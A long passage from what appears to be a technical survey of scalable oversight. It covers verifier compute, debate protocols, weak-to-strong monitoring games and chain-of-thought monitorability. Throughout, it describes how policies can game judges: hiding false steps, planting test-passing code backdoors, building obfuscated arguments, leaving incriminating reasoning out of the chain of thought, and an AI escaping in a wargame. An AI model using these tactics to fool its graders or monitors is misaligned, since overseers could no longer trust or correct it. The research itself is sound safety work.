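An overseer could also use spare compute to solve the problem itself several times and take the most common answer. Singhi and colleagues compared this with verification at equal compute. Earlier studies had compared the two by number of solutions, which made verification look efficient because it needed a quarter as many. But when each solution gets 32 checks, each twice as long as the solution, one checked solution takes as much compute as 65 unchecked ones.

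| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Compute to beat it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B on MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | nearly double |
| QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

The MATH tests used 128 problems, so 3.8% is about five problems at most. The large relative gain on AIME 2024 started from a low score. Voting did better at low budgets in every case, but it stopped improving after about 128 solutions, so further gains required checking. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is more likely to be in the minority.

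They also worked out how to divide a growing budget $C$ between the number of solutions $S$ and the number of checks per solution $V$:

$$S_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.39}$$

The best use of 100 times the compute is to generate about 14 times as many solutions and run about 6 times as many checks on each.

These results suggest that when answers are short and comparable, an overseer may gain more from moderate extra compute by using it to build an answer key through voting than by checking the policy's work repeatedly. When the task is a proof or a transit design, no two answers match, so voting cannot select one and checking is the main option left.

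The balance also shifts towards checking when solutions take much more compute than checks. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, a paper from the chip company Cerebras, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to rate two answers at once. This verifier sees the finished answers without the long reasoning behind them. The system generates two answers and generates more only if the verifier rates both as wrong. It beat voting when the limit on the number of answers was low and roughly equalled it when the limit was high, with as little as a third of the tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2025, it reached 77% accuracy with three quarters of the tokens that voting used.

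Besides solution length, the two papers differ in how they allocate checks. Singhi and colleagues gave every solution a fixed number of checks, whereas Garg and colleagues' system stops as soon as the verifier accepts a solution. An overseer can similarly give every episode a quick check and use more compute only where the verdict is uncertain, though this doesn't help with wrong answers that the quick check passes confidently.

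Verifiers that write out their reasoning select answers better than direct judges do. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compared reasoning judges that chose among 8 answers with direct judges that chose among 64, at similar total compute. The reasoning judges did better by 4.3% to 6.6% on average across seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and code. The comparison didn't include majority voting, so it doesn't contradict the results of Singhi and colleagues.

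Judging can also begin before an answer is complete. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used a direct judge with 7 billion parameters to score each step as the policy wrote it. Their system dropped weak lines of reasoning early and picked the best of ten complete runs. On the competition problems in MATH-500, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 43.8% to 65.4% and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 71.2% to 81.4%. The baseline was a single attempt, so the gain comes from the extra attempts as well as the judge. The system was weaker on the hardest of the five difficulty levels, which the paper attributes to less reliable step scores. An overseer has the same problem, because training keeps the policy working near the limit of its ability.

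### DeepSeekMath-V2 trains on the verifier's score

Fewer experiments use a generative verifier to supply the training reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, which have no final answer to match and which a program can't check.

Mathematicians first scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier then learned to predict these scores by reinforcement learning. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's.

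A verifier could still earn that reward if it gave a bad proof the right score but pointed to an error that wasn't there. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's criticisms, and a *meta-verifier* learned to predict those scores. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. The true improvement may be smaller, because the verifier was trained to raise the meta-verifier's scores.

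The verifier then became the overseer of a proof generator. The generator had to write a proof and an assessment of it, and its reward, provided the format was right, was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

The second term is high when the generator predicts the verifier's score and gives good reasons. A generator can earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it rates the proof as worthless, but earns nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. Shao and colleagues added this term because a generator asked to check its own proof tended to rate it as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

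As the generator improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to find in one attempt. The verifier needed training on these new proofs, and labelling them by hand was slow. So Shao and colleagues spent more compute on each label:

1. The verifier analyses the proof $n$ times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the model makes $m$ checks of the criticism. The criticism counts if most of the checks confirm it.
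3. If at least $k$ confirmed analyses give the lowest score, that score becomes the label. (This $k$ is a number of analyses, not the cost ratio.)
4. If no criticism survives, the proof gets a 1. If the result is unclear, the proof goes to a human expert or out of the dataset.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

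This is close to Christiano's loop of amplification and distillation, applied to the overseer. Many calls to the current verifier act together as a slower, stronger judge, and the next verifier is trained to reach the same verdicts in a single call. The generator and the verifier start each round from related copies of the same model, so the verifier's advantage has to come from compute and training rather than a larger network.

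### What that verifier costs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* doesn't give values for $n$, $m$ and $k$ or the length of the analyses, so any estimate of the compute ratio rests on assumptions. Since the generator and verifier are the same size, we can compare their compute by how much they write. Suppose an analysis is between a quarter and the full length of a proof attempt, including the generator's reasoning. Reading adds little compute, because the verifier receives only the finished proof, which the server can store for reuse.

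| Use of the verifier | Calls per proof | Cost ratio with short analyses | Cost ratio with long analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training (one call for the proof, one for the self-assessment) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Scoring single attempts in the evaluation | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Search for solutions to contest problems | 64 | 16 | 64 |
| Labelling, if $n = 64$, $m = 8$ and 5% of analyses report a problem | 90 | 22 | 90 |

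The 8 and 64 come from the paper. The two calls in the first row are the fewest that the reward formula allows, and the last row is an illustration. Under the general form of the one-tenth rule, a developer willing to double the policy's bill could run a 64-call overseer on 1.6% to 6.3% of episodes.

The training scheme avoids most of this expense by using the cheap verifier for every reward and the expensive procedure only for labels. Suppose 2% of proofs get the 90-call treatment. With short analyses, the average cost per episode is

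$$C = P(1 + 0.5 + 0.02 \times 22) \approx 1.9P$$

With long analyses it is about $4.8P$. Running the 90-call procedure on every proof would take $23P$ to $91P$. These figures exclude the verifier's own reinforcement learning, which adds substantial compute because the verifier also has to write many analyses as it trains.

Labelling uses the most compute on obviously wrong proofs, which need it least, because nearly all 64 analyses report a problem and the procedure makes up to 576 calls. A developer could avoid most of these calls by stopping once a few confirmed criticisms agree.

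The contest results are the best evidence that the verifier's high scores reflected correct proofs. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. In each of up to 16 rounds, it then took the 64 best proofs and rewrote each one eight times, once in response to each of eight analyses, producing 512 new proofs. If every new proof also got 64 analyses, a full search would involve about 8,000 proofs and half a million analyses. Such a search also strongly favours flawed proofs that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Yet human experts confirmed complete solutions to 20 of 24 problems from three contests, including 5 of 6 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each of those 20 solutions had passed all 64 of its analyses.

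The same paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is less informative. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat both models in every category on 91 problems, but its own verifier graded the results, and the model had been trained to get high grades from that verifier or earlier versions of it.

A generative verifier can supply the reward for a successful training run. We don't know how much each part of its compute contributed, because Shao and colleagues didn't train comparable generators against verifiers that used different amounts of compute. Liu and colleagues left the use of their judge in reinforcement learning to future work. No published curve shows whether 64 calls per label would produce a better policy than 8.

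### Where more compute doesn't help

Calling a judge repeatedly doesn't correct mistakes it makes on every call. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 studies and system reports, lists two weaknesses of model judges: superficial cues can sway them, and policies can learn to game them. If a judge always gives higher scores to answers that open with a phrase that sounds like careful reasoning, 64 calls will all reward the phrase, and the policy will soon open every answer with it. Asking the judge to name specific errors helps with flawed arguments, but such a phrase can stop it from looking for errors.

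Judges also reject correct answers. Li and colleagues point out that even rule-based checkers do this when a right answer appears in an unexpected form. Checking step by step makes false rejections more likely, because the judge could wrongly flag any step. If it flags 2% of sound steps and one flag is enough to reject, a sound 10-step solution passes 82% of the time, and a sound 100-step solution 13%. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* found that real judges that checked each step let few wrong answers through, but rejected more right ones than judges that looked at the whole answer.

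Both that paper and Bilal and colleagues averaged the step scores, which reduces the effect of false alarms but can hide a fatal error. A 50-step solution with one step scored 0 and the rest scored 1 averages 0.98, higher than a sound solution whose steps average 0.95. A policy trained on such an average can hide a false step among many trivial ones, especially if it writes long answers.

More candidates give a judge more chances to be fooled. Suppose nearly every attempt at a problem is wrong, and 1% of wrong attempts get a perfect score. The chance that at least one attempt fools the judge is about 8% among 8 attempts and 47% among 64. In the selection experiment, direct judges' choices stopped improving or got worse as candidates were added, most clearly for code. Reasoning judges held up better, but they never ranked more than 8 candidates, so it is unknown how they would do with 64.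 Reinforcement learning is a harder test because a run can include millions of attempts. Even a mistake that rarely fools the judge will get through a few times, and each time the reward makes the policy more likely to repeat it.

An overseer made from the policy, or from a closely related model, also tends to miss what the policy missed. Before training, Garg and colleagues' verifier gave high scores to nearly everything, including pairs in which both answers were wrong. Majority voting also fails on such pairs when the two wrong answers agree. After reinforcement learning on labeled answers, the verifier caught many more of these pairs and could judge models larger than itself.

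That improvement came from information the model didn't already have. Garg and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with a single numerical answer that a program could check reliably, and Shao and colleagues paid mathematicians to score both proofs and criticisms. For transit designs, it isn't easy to get a checkable answer or an expert consensus. Without one of them, a developer can't tell whether a judge using ten times as much compute is finding more flaws or only repeating its first opinion.

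## Overseeing with less compute than the policy uses

On some tasks, an overseer can check an answer with much less compute than the policy used to find it. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and nobody has published its factors. If a policy found them after a month of reasoning, a laptop could confirm the answer in a fraction of a second by multiplying them together.

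Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has names for the two kinds of work. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length $n$, such as $n^3$. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer. NP is the class for which such an algorithm can confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence, such as a factor. Most experts believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares P to training on tasks that people can demonstrate, and NP to training on tasks where they can only recognise a good result.

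### Checks that a program can run

In most of the training runs described earlier, a program compared the final answer with a known one, ran the policy's code against tests, or checked a formal proof. A *formal proof* is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a program confirm that each step follows from the rules. The ratio of the overseer's compute to the policy's is usually close to zero for these checks, so a developer can check every episode. Slow software tests are an exception, as DeepSeek found with R1.

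A policy can't talk a proof checker into accepting a false step. What it can do is pass the check without doing what the developer wanted, and each type of check leaves room for that:

- Matching a known answer doesn't test the reasoning behind it, and it works only on tasks that someone has already solved.
- Tests cover only some inputs. If a program fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss the fault 99.9% of the time.
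- A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement means what the developer intended.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) describes a game in which one model adds a hidden fault, or *backdoor*, to a working program. The altered program must still pass the original tests, which the model can't see, but give a wrong output on an input the model chooses. Models succeeded often enough for the game to work, so a policy rewarded only for passing tests could earn the full reward for code with a backdoor.

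Nobody can write a test or a formal statement that defines a good transit design. A program could check that the design's budget adds up, but not whether its ridership model is sensible. To judge the ridership model, an overseer with less compute than the policy needs some other source of help.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

Irving and colleagues proposed getting that help from a second strong model. In a *debate*, two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, who can be much weaker than either model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

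In the transit example, a second debater with as much compute as the policy could find the oddity in the ridership model and would earn a reward for pointing it out. The judge would then only have to check that oddity.

Counting primes shows how far this can go. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on:

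| Range in dispute | Primes in it | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

At the end, Alice has to defend the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 times 5. Four splits settle a dispute about 16 numbers, and 100 splits would be enough for $2^{100}$ numbers. With 100 splits, the judge would do about a hundred additions and test one number.

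The theorem of Irving and colleagues generalises this. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the program runs. It includes all of NP, and it also includes problems that seem to take exponentially many steps, such as perfect play in many board games. For any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge $H$ for which the right answer wins under optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many turns. A "yes" to the question $q$ means that

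$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she can answer with another, and so on until the judge agrees with her. A judge who sees only one model's answer and evidence can settle only questions in NP.

*Optimal play* means that both debaters always find their best move, which can take an enormous amount of compute. The judge's work is small only because the debaters do this computation. For example, Bob needs the true counts to know which half of the range is wrong. The best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes up to $2^n$ takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, or roughly $10^{15}$ when $n$ is 100.

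For real models, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. A debater arguing in words can make things up, but these debaters could mislead the judge only by choosing which real pixels to show.

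### What honesty costs a debater

If defending the truth takes more compute than defending a lie, a debater with limited compute may learn to lie. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols that limit how much compute the honest debater needs. Suppose a question can be answered in $T$ steps, each checkable by a person. The honest debater can then win in about $T \log T$ steps, even against a liar with unlimited compute. The judge consults a person a constant number of times, however large $T$ is.

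In the simplest version of debate, Alice writes out all her working, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Debaters can also question a copy of their opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for the opponent to keep a lie consistent. Using debate, a developer could train a model to write long contracts while showing a human rater only a fixed number of sentences from each.

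*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a computation made up of $s$ simple logical operations, a judge needs to read only $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of the debate, or about 33 bits for a billion operations. But Alice has to write down the result of every operation, and Bob has to find the wrong result. The paper's model puts no limit on either debater's compute.

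The 2023 paper has a separate protocol for human judgements that vary from person to person. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would call that study clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks human raters and compares their answers with her estimate. The protocol needs a limit, $K$, on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors in such estimates. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most $K$ points.

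The number of judgements grows with $K^2$ but not with $T$, so it is constant for a fixed $K$. But with $K = 1$, the published formula gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed question. A practical version would presumably need far fewer, because proofs of this kind rarely aim for small constants, but a developer can't assume it would need only a handful.

The larger overhead comes from $T$, the number of steps in an argument that a person could check. A model may reach its answer in far fewer steps, using concepts that no person has. Alice would then have to write an argument far longer than her own reasoning, and sometimes no argument of feasible length may exist.

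### Obfuscated arguments

Alice could save compute by writing out only the parts of the argument that Bob challenges, as in the prime-counting debate. But a dishonest debater can exploit this. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found fixes for several problems, including evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but not for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. In these, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step.

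They illustrate this with RSA-2048. Suppose Alice claims that the number has no prime factors other than itself. She splits this into the claims that it has none below some number $X$ and none above it. A quick test shows Bob that factors exist, but not where they are. If he could always tell which half to challenge, he could factor the number. He therefore has to guess, and the judge will almost certainly end up looking at a small range that contains no factor.

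An honest argument can look the same to the judge. In both cases, one debater defends a long argument, the other says it contains a mistake somewhere, and every step the judge checks turns out to be right. In the RSA example, Bob could probably explain why his own proof is more trustworthy, but Barnes and Christiano found no comparable explanation in their physics debates.

They also describe how a dishonest debater can build these arguments, by repeatedly picking a claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many such choices, the debater either holds a position that happens to be true or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

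Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are small relative to the compute used in training, unless the arguments can survive many mistakes. Bob can always challenge a random part, but he will rarely find the flaw. If each claim splits into five, three levels of splitting produce 125 claims at the bottom. If one of those is false and Bob guesses his way down, he finds it once in 125 debates on average. With ten levels, he finds it once in about 10 million. The judge's work per debate barely changes, but the developer pays for millions of debates from which the policy learns nothing.

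The 2023 protocols avoid the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument, which gives up the savings from exploring only part of it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep those savings by giving Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is. A round works like this:

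1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim. After $d$ levels, human judgement settles the last one.

Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she earns more when the error is larger. Suppose she has built an obfuscated argument in which one of the $q$ subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a $1/q$ chance of being false. Alice can't improve on his estimates, so she can't find one to attack and earns almost nothing.

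Bob can exploit the protocol by rating each subclaim of a sound argument slightly too low. An honest Alice is safe from this only if the argument is *stable* and she can answer every subclaim that comes up. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing.

Under these two conditions, an honest Alice has an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly all questions. Stability isn't needed for the limit on a dishonest Alice. Whatever she does, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average payoff to

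$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more compute. A developer could therefore judge from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked. The paper's original theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, and a version from July 2026 corrects it.

The payoff and Bob's compute both depend on the structure of the argument. His compute, measured in calls to Alice's model, has an upper bound that includes the factor $q\,2^{3q}$. The table gives both for four structures, assuming that all three levels of the argument have the same one:

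| What supports each claim | $\rho$ | Honest payoff, at least | Factor in Bob's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three true subclaims, any two of which are enough | 1.5 | 1/5 | 1,536 |
| Three true subclaims, all of them needed | 3 | 1/81 | 1,536 |
| Nine subclaims, six of them true, and the majority decides | 3 | 1/81 | 1.2 billion |
| Nine true subclaims, all of them needed | 9 | 1/6,561 | 1.2 billion |

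Small groups of overlapping evidence do best. A small payoff slows training because noise obscures the difference between honesty and dishonesty. Bob's compute also grows with $1/\eta^2$, and $\eta$ has to be well below the honest payoff to be useful, so the small payoffs in the bottom rows also raise the compute he needs. These compute requirements are upper bounds, and a trained estimator might need far less. But the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and it constructs him using the true answers, so a developer has to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

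The protocol is conservative and will reject some true arguments. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example, because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only the rest. For code review, they suggest that Alice provide enough tests that her case doesn't depend on any one of them.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second debater. They note that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth, and that both conditions may fail in practice. In their protocols, a single model proves to the judge that it carried out a computation correctly, including any steps that rely on human judgement. In one version, the judge can check only a sample of those judgements, provided that changing a small fraction of them would not change the result.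 If at least 1% of the judgements are wrong, 300 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation, because when the result depends on every judgement being right, the judge must check them all.

The results that deal with uncertain human judgement therefore all require some tolerance for error, whether as a small $K$, a small $\rho$ or a conclusion that still holds if a few answers are wrong. A transit design supported by three independent forecasts might qualify. If the design instead depended on a single delicate calculation, it would not qualify, and the overseer would need to use a formal check or go through the whole argument.

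### Who pays for the debate

The overseer's cost includes the debaters' compute as well as the judge's:

| Scheme | What the judge does | What the debaters do |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with optimal play (2018) | Polynomial-time work | Unlimited work |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | A constant number of human judgements | About $T \log T$ steps for the honest side, including a full written argument |
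| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | A human judgement at the end | The prover splits claims, and the estimator may call the prover's model very many times |
| Single-prover protocols (2026) | Spot checks on human judgements | One prover does the task and proves that it did |

Suppose a policy uses 100,000 tokens to produce an answer. An opponent uses another 100,000 to look for flaws, the policy uses 20,000 to defend itself, and the judge writes 2,000. The judge uses only 2% as many tokens as the policy used to produce the answer, but the whole debate adds 122,000 tokens, or 1.22 times as many. A developer willing to double its token use could hold a debate on 82% of episodes.

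Limiting the opponent to 10,000 tokens lowers the ratio to 0.32. Every episode can then have a debate, and the overseer as a whole uses less compute than the policy. But the opponent now has a tenth of the policy's tokens to find what the policy may have found, so the capability margin that ALBA relied on may be gone.

In self-play, one model takes both sides, so some of the compute spent on the opponent's tokens also trains that model. Human time is easier to save than compute. Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict the judge's verdict. A person would then need to judge only some of the debates, but the debaters would still have to hold all of them.

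The compute needed after training depends on the scheme. In the 2018 proposal, the finished model answers without a debate. In the 2023 scheme, the opponent keeps running, and users trust an answer only if the opponent raises no objection. Every answer therefore takes extra compute, which is the kind of overhead that distillation was supposed to avoid.

### How weaker judges have done so far

Experiments offer some support for debate, but mostly in comparison with a poor alternative called *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with human and model judges. When the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with a debate. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

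A harder test is whether a debate makes judges more accurate than they were before it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped people but had mixed results for weaker models. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall could be due to chance ($p = 0.068$), but most settings showed no comparable gain. A developer who replaces human judges with a weaker model therefore can't assume that debate will help the model as it helped people.

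Engels and colleagues used four games to measure how oversight changes with the gap in ability between a *guard* and the opponent it tries to stop. They rated models separately in each role and compared these ratings with the models' general Elo on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model's answer is better. They fitted lines to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the guard's. A 400-point Elo gap means the stronger side should win about 91% of ordinary contests.

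| Game | What the guard does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Works out, with other players, who among them is secretly eliminating the rest | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spots a program with a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keeps a fictional AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, so debate's 51.7% isn't much better than the other results. The estimates also allow for *nested* oversight, in which a guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Even with the best number of steps, success usually falls as the gap between the first guard and the strongest model widens.

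The trends behind these numbers are more encouraging for debate. As models became more capable, they got better at judging debates but no better at winning them, whether they argued for a true answer or a false one. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than guards because more capable attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked and passed the tests. Their backdoors were not better hidden, since guards caught them about as often as those from weaker models.

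The percentages deserve less weight. In the backdoor games that the models played, even the strongest attackers didn't do much better than 50% against the weakest guards. The 10.0% comes from the fitted lines and depends on the trends continuing without levelling off. Engels and colleagues also told models to be deceptive instead of training them to be. Their guards were weaker models, not models with less time to think, so the results don't show what happens when an overseer of equal ability gets a tenth of the policy's compute.

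### McAleer and Brown on small monitors

Researchers disagree about whether a small monitor that uses little compute can keep up with reasoning models. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Noam Brown presented Stephen McAleer's slides and disagreed with some of them. McAleer thinks simpler, more trustworthy models are unlikely to work as monitors at scale because reasoning models will become capable enough to outsmart them. Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's o1, thinks weaker models may be able to monitor stronger ones because monitoring is the easier task, though he called McAleer's worry valid.

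Brown's argument applies the gap between solving and checking to misbehaviour. It is convincing when a flaw is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, such as an agent deleting a failing test. McAleer's argument is more convincing when the policy can choose among many ways to earn its reward, since longer thinking helps it find one the monitor will miss. If the policy's compute grows while the monitor's stays the same, the monitor's task may get harder, even if it remains easier than the policy's. The backdoor results fit Brown's view a little better, but no attacker in that game had trained against its guard.

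McAleer proposes oversight that grows with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. His main example is a grader trained against a model that tries to fool it, on tasks where the developer knows the truth. Brown pointed out in the talk that such a grader might be robust on those tasks and fail on others, where nobody can tell whether it has been fooled.

Under this proposal, the grader could still be fast and use little compute per evaluation. If training the grader takes as much compute as a million policy episodes, and the grader then scores 5 million, its training adds 20% to the policy's compute. McAleer's position is therefore compatible with a low ratio of overseer compute to policy compute, provided the developer counts the compute used to train the overseer as well as to run it.

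### Relying on readable reasoning

Much of the hope for monitors that use little compute depends on their being able to read the policy's chain of thought. If the policy writes that the ridership model counts some passengers twice and that this makes its design look better, even a weak monitor can spot the problem. If the policy doesn't write this, the monitor has to find the double counting itself, which may take as much compute as the policy used.

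A chain of thought may not contain the information a monitor needs, because training shapes it to produce answers that earn a high reward, and the monitor uses it for a different purpose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that monitoring works when training happens to preserve that information in a usable form. The experiments include models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it or had directly pressured the policy to satisfy a monitor. Further training largely restored monitorability in these models and also improved it in models without such damage. This further training used no feedback from a monitor, so the policy had no particular monitor to evade.

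Larger policies may also be easier to oversee. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely, regardless of later training. Those steps are then a better guide to how the model reached its answer, although they can still leave out what a monitor most needs to know.

A developer that wants an overseer that uses little compute therefore has to be careful about how it uses the monitor. If the monitor's verdict on the reasoning becomes part of the reward, training rewards the policy for leaving incriminating sentences out. The developer can instead use the verdict only to decide which episodes get a full evaluation, but any penalty that follows still puts some pressure on what the policy writes. Training the policy to reason in fewer tokens carries a similar risk. It saves compute on each episode, but if the shorter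 text omits what the monitor relied on, the overseer needs more compute to compensate.

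## Choosing a decomposition scheme when the policy is slow

In the 2018 experiments on amplification, the model answered in a few symbols, and the amplified system did better by splitting each question and asking the model about the parts. A reasoning model can do much of this splitting by itself. To design a transit system, for example, it can forecast ridership, draw the routes, estimate the construction cost, and redraw the routes if the cost is too high, all in one chain of thought. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) formalises this idea by treating the choice of an answer as one large classification, which the chain of thought breaks into a tree of smaller ones.

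This raises the standard that amplification has to meet. Let $S_1(C)$ be the score of one chain of thought with compute $C$, and $S_D(C)$ the score of a system that splits the question explicitly and uses the same compute in total. An overseer with $k$ times the policy's compute $P$ leads the policy by

$$S_D(kP) - S_1(P) = \big[S_D(kP) - S_1(kP)\big] + \big[S_1(kP) - S_1(P)\big]$$

The last bracket is what the policy would gain by thinking $k$ times as long, and the bracket before it is what splitting adds. The 2018 model couldn't think longer, so the whole gain came from splitting. With a reasoning model, the last bracket can be large. If the splitting bracket is negative, the developer would get a better overseer for the same compute by letting a single call think longer.

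*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) applies the same accounting to published results. In one set of experiments, single answers averaged 67.0% accuracy, and a debate among five copies of the model reached 71.5%. But a majority vote over the copies' opening answers, written before any copy had read the others, scored 74.7%, so the discussion that followed used extra compute and lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

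### One long chain against several agents

Most evidence on the splitting term comes from *multi-agent systems*, in which several model calls work on parts of a task, or argue about the whole of it, and exchange messages. An overseer that decomposes its judgement is a system of this kind. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one chain of thought and five multi-agent designs the same total budget of thinking tokens. The questions required linking several facts about the world. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions, for three of the five designs:

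| Thinking tokens allowed | One chain | Steps in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

The single chain led at all four budgets, although debate came within a point at the larger ones. At 100 tokens, which is outside those four budgets, most of the multi-agent designs beat the single chain, but no system could reason usefully with so few tokens. The parallel design, which most resembles a decomposing overseer, scored 39.9% with 10,000 tokens, less than the single chain scored with 1,000. An overseer built that way would have done worse on these questions than the policy, even with ten times the policy's budget.

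Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $T$ all the text that a single chain has in view, and $M$ the messages that agents write from that text. Then

$$I(Y; T) \ge I(Y; M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument assumes that the model makes full use of everything in view, and real models don't. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, the chain divided into steps did better than the unbroken one. At 30%, the unbroken chain was still ahead.

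Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit covers nine studies, including this one. In 474 comparisons where the baseline also got several samples or a matched budget, the multi-agent system scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not beat the baseline in 74% of them. Where the studies matched a specific resource, the deficit was only 1.2 points. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the averages may make multi-agent systems look worse than they usually are.

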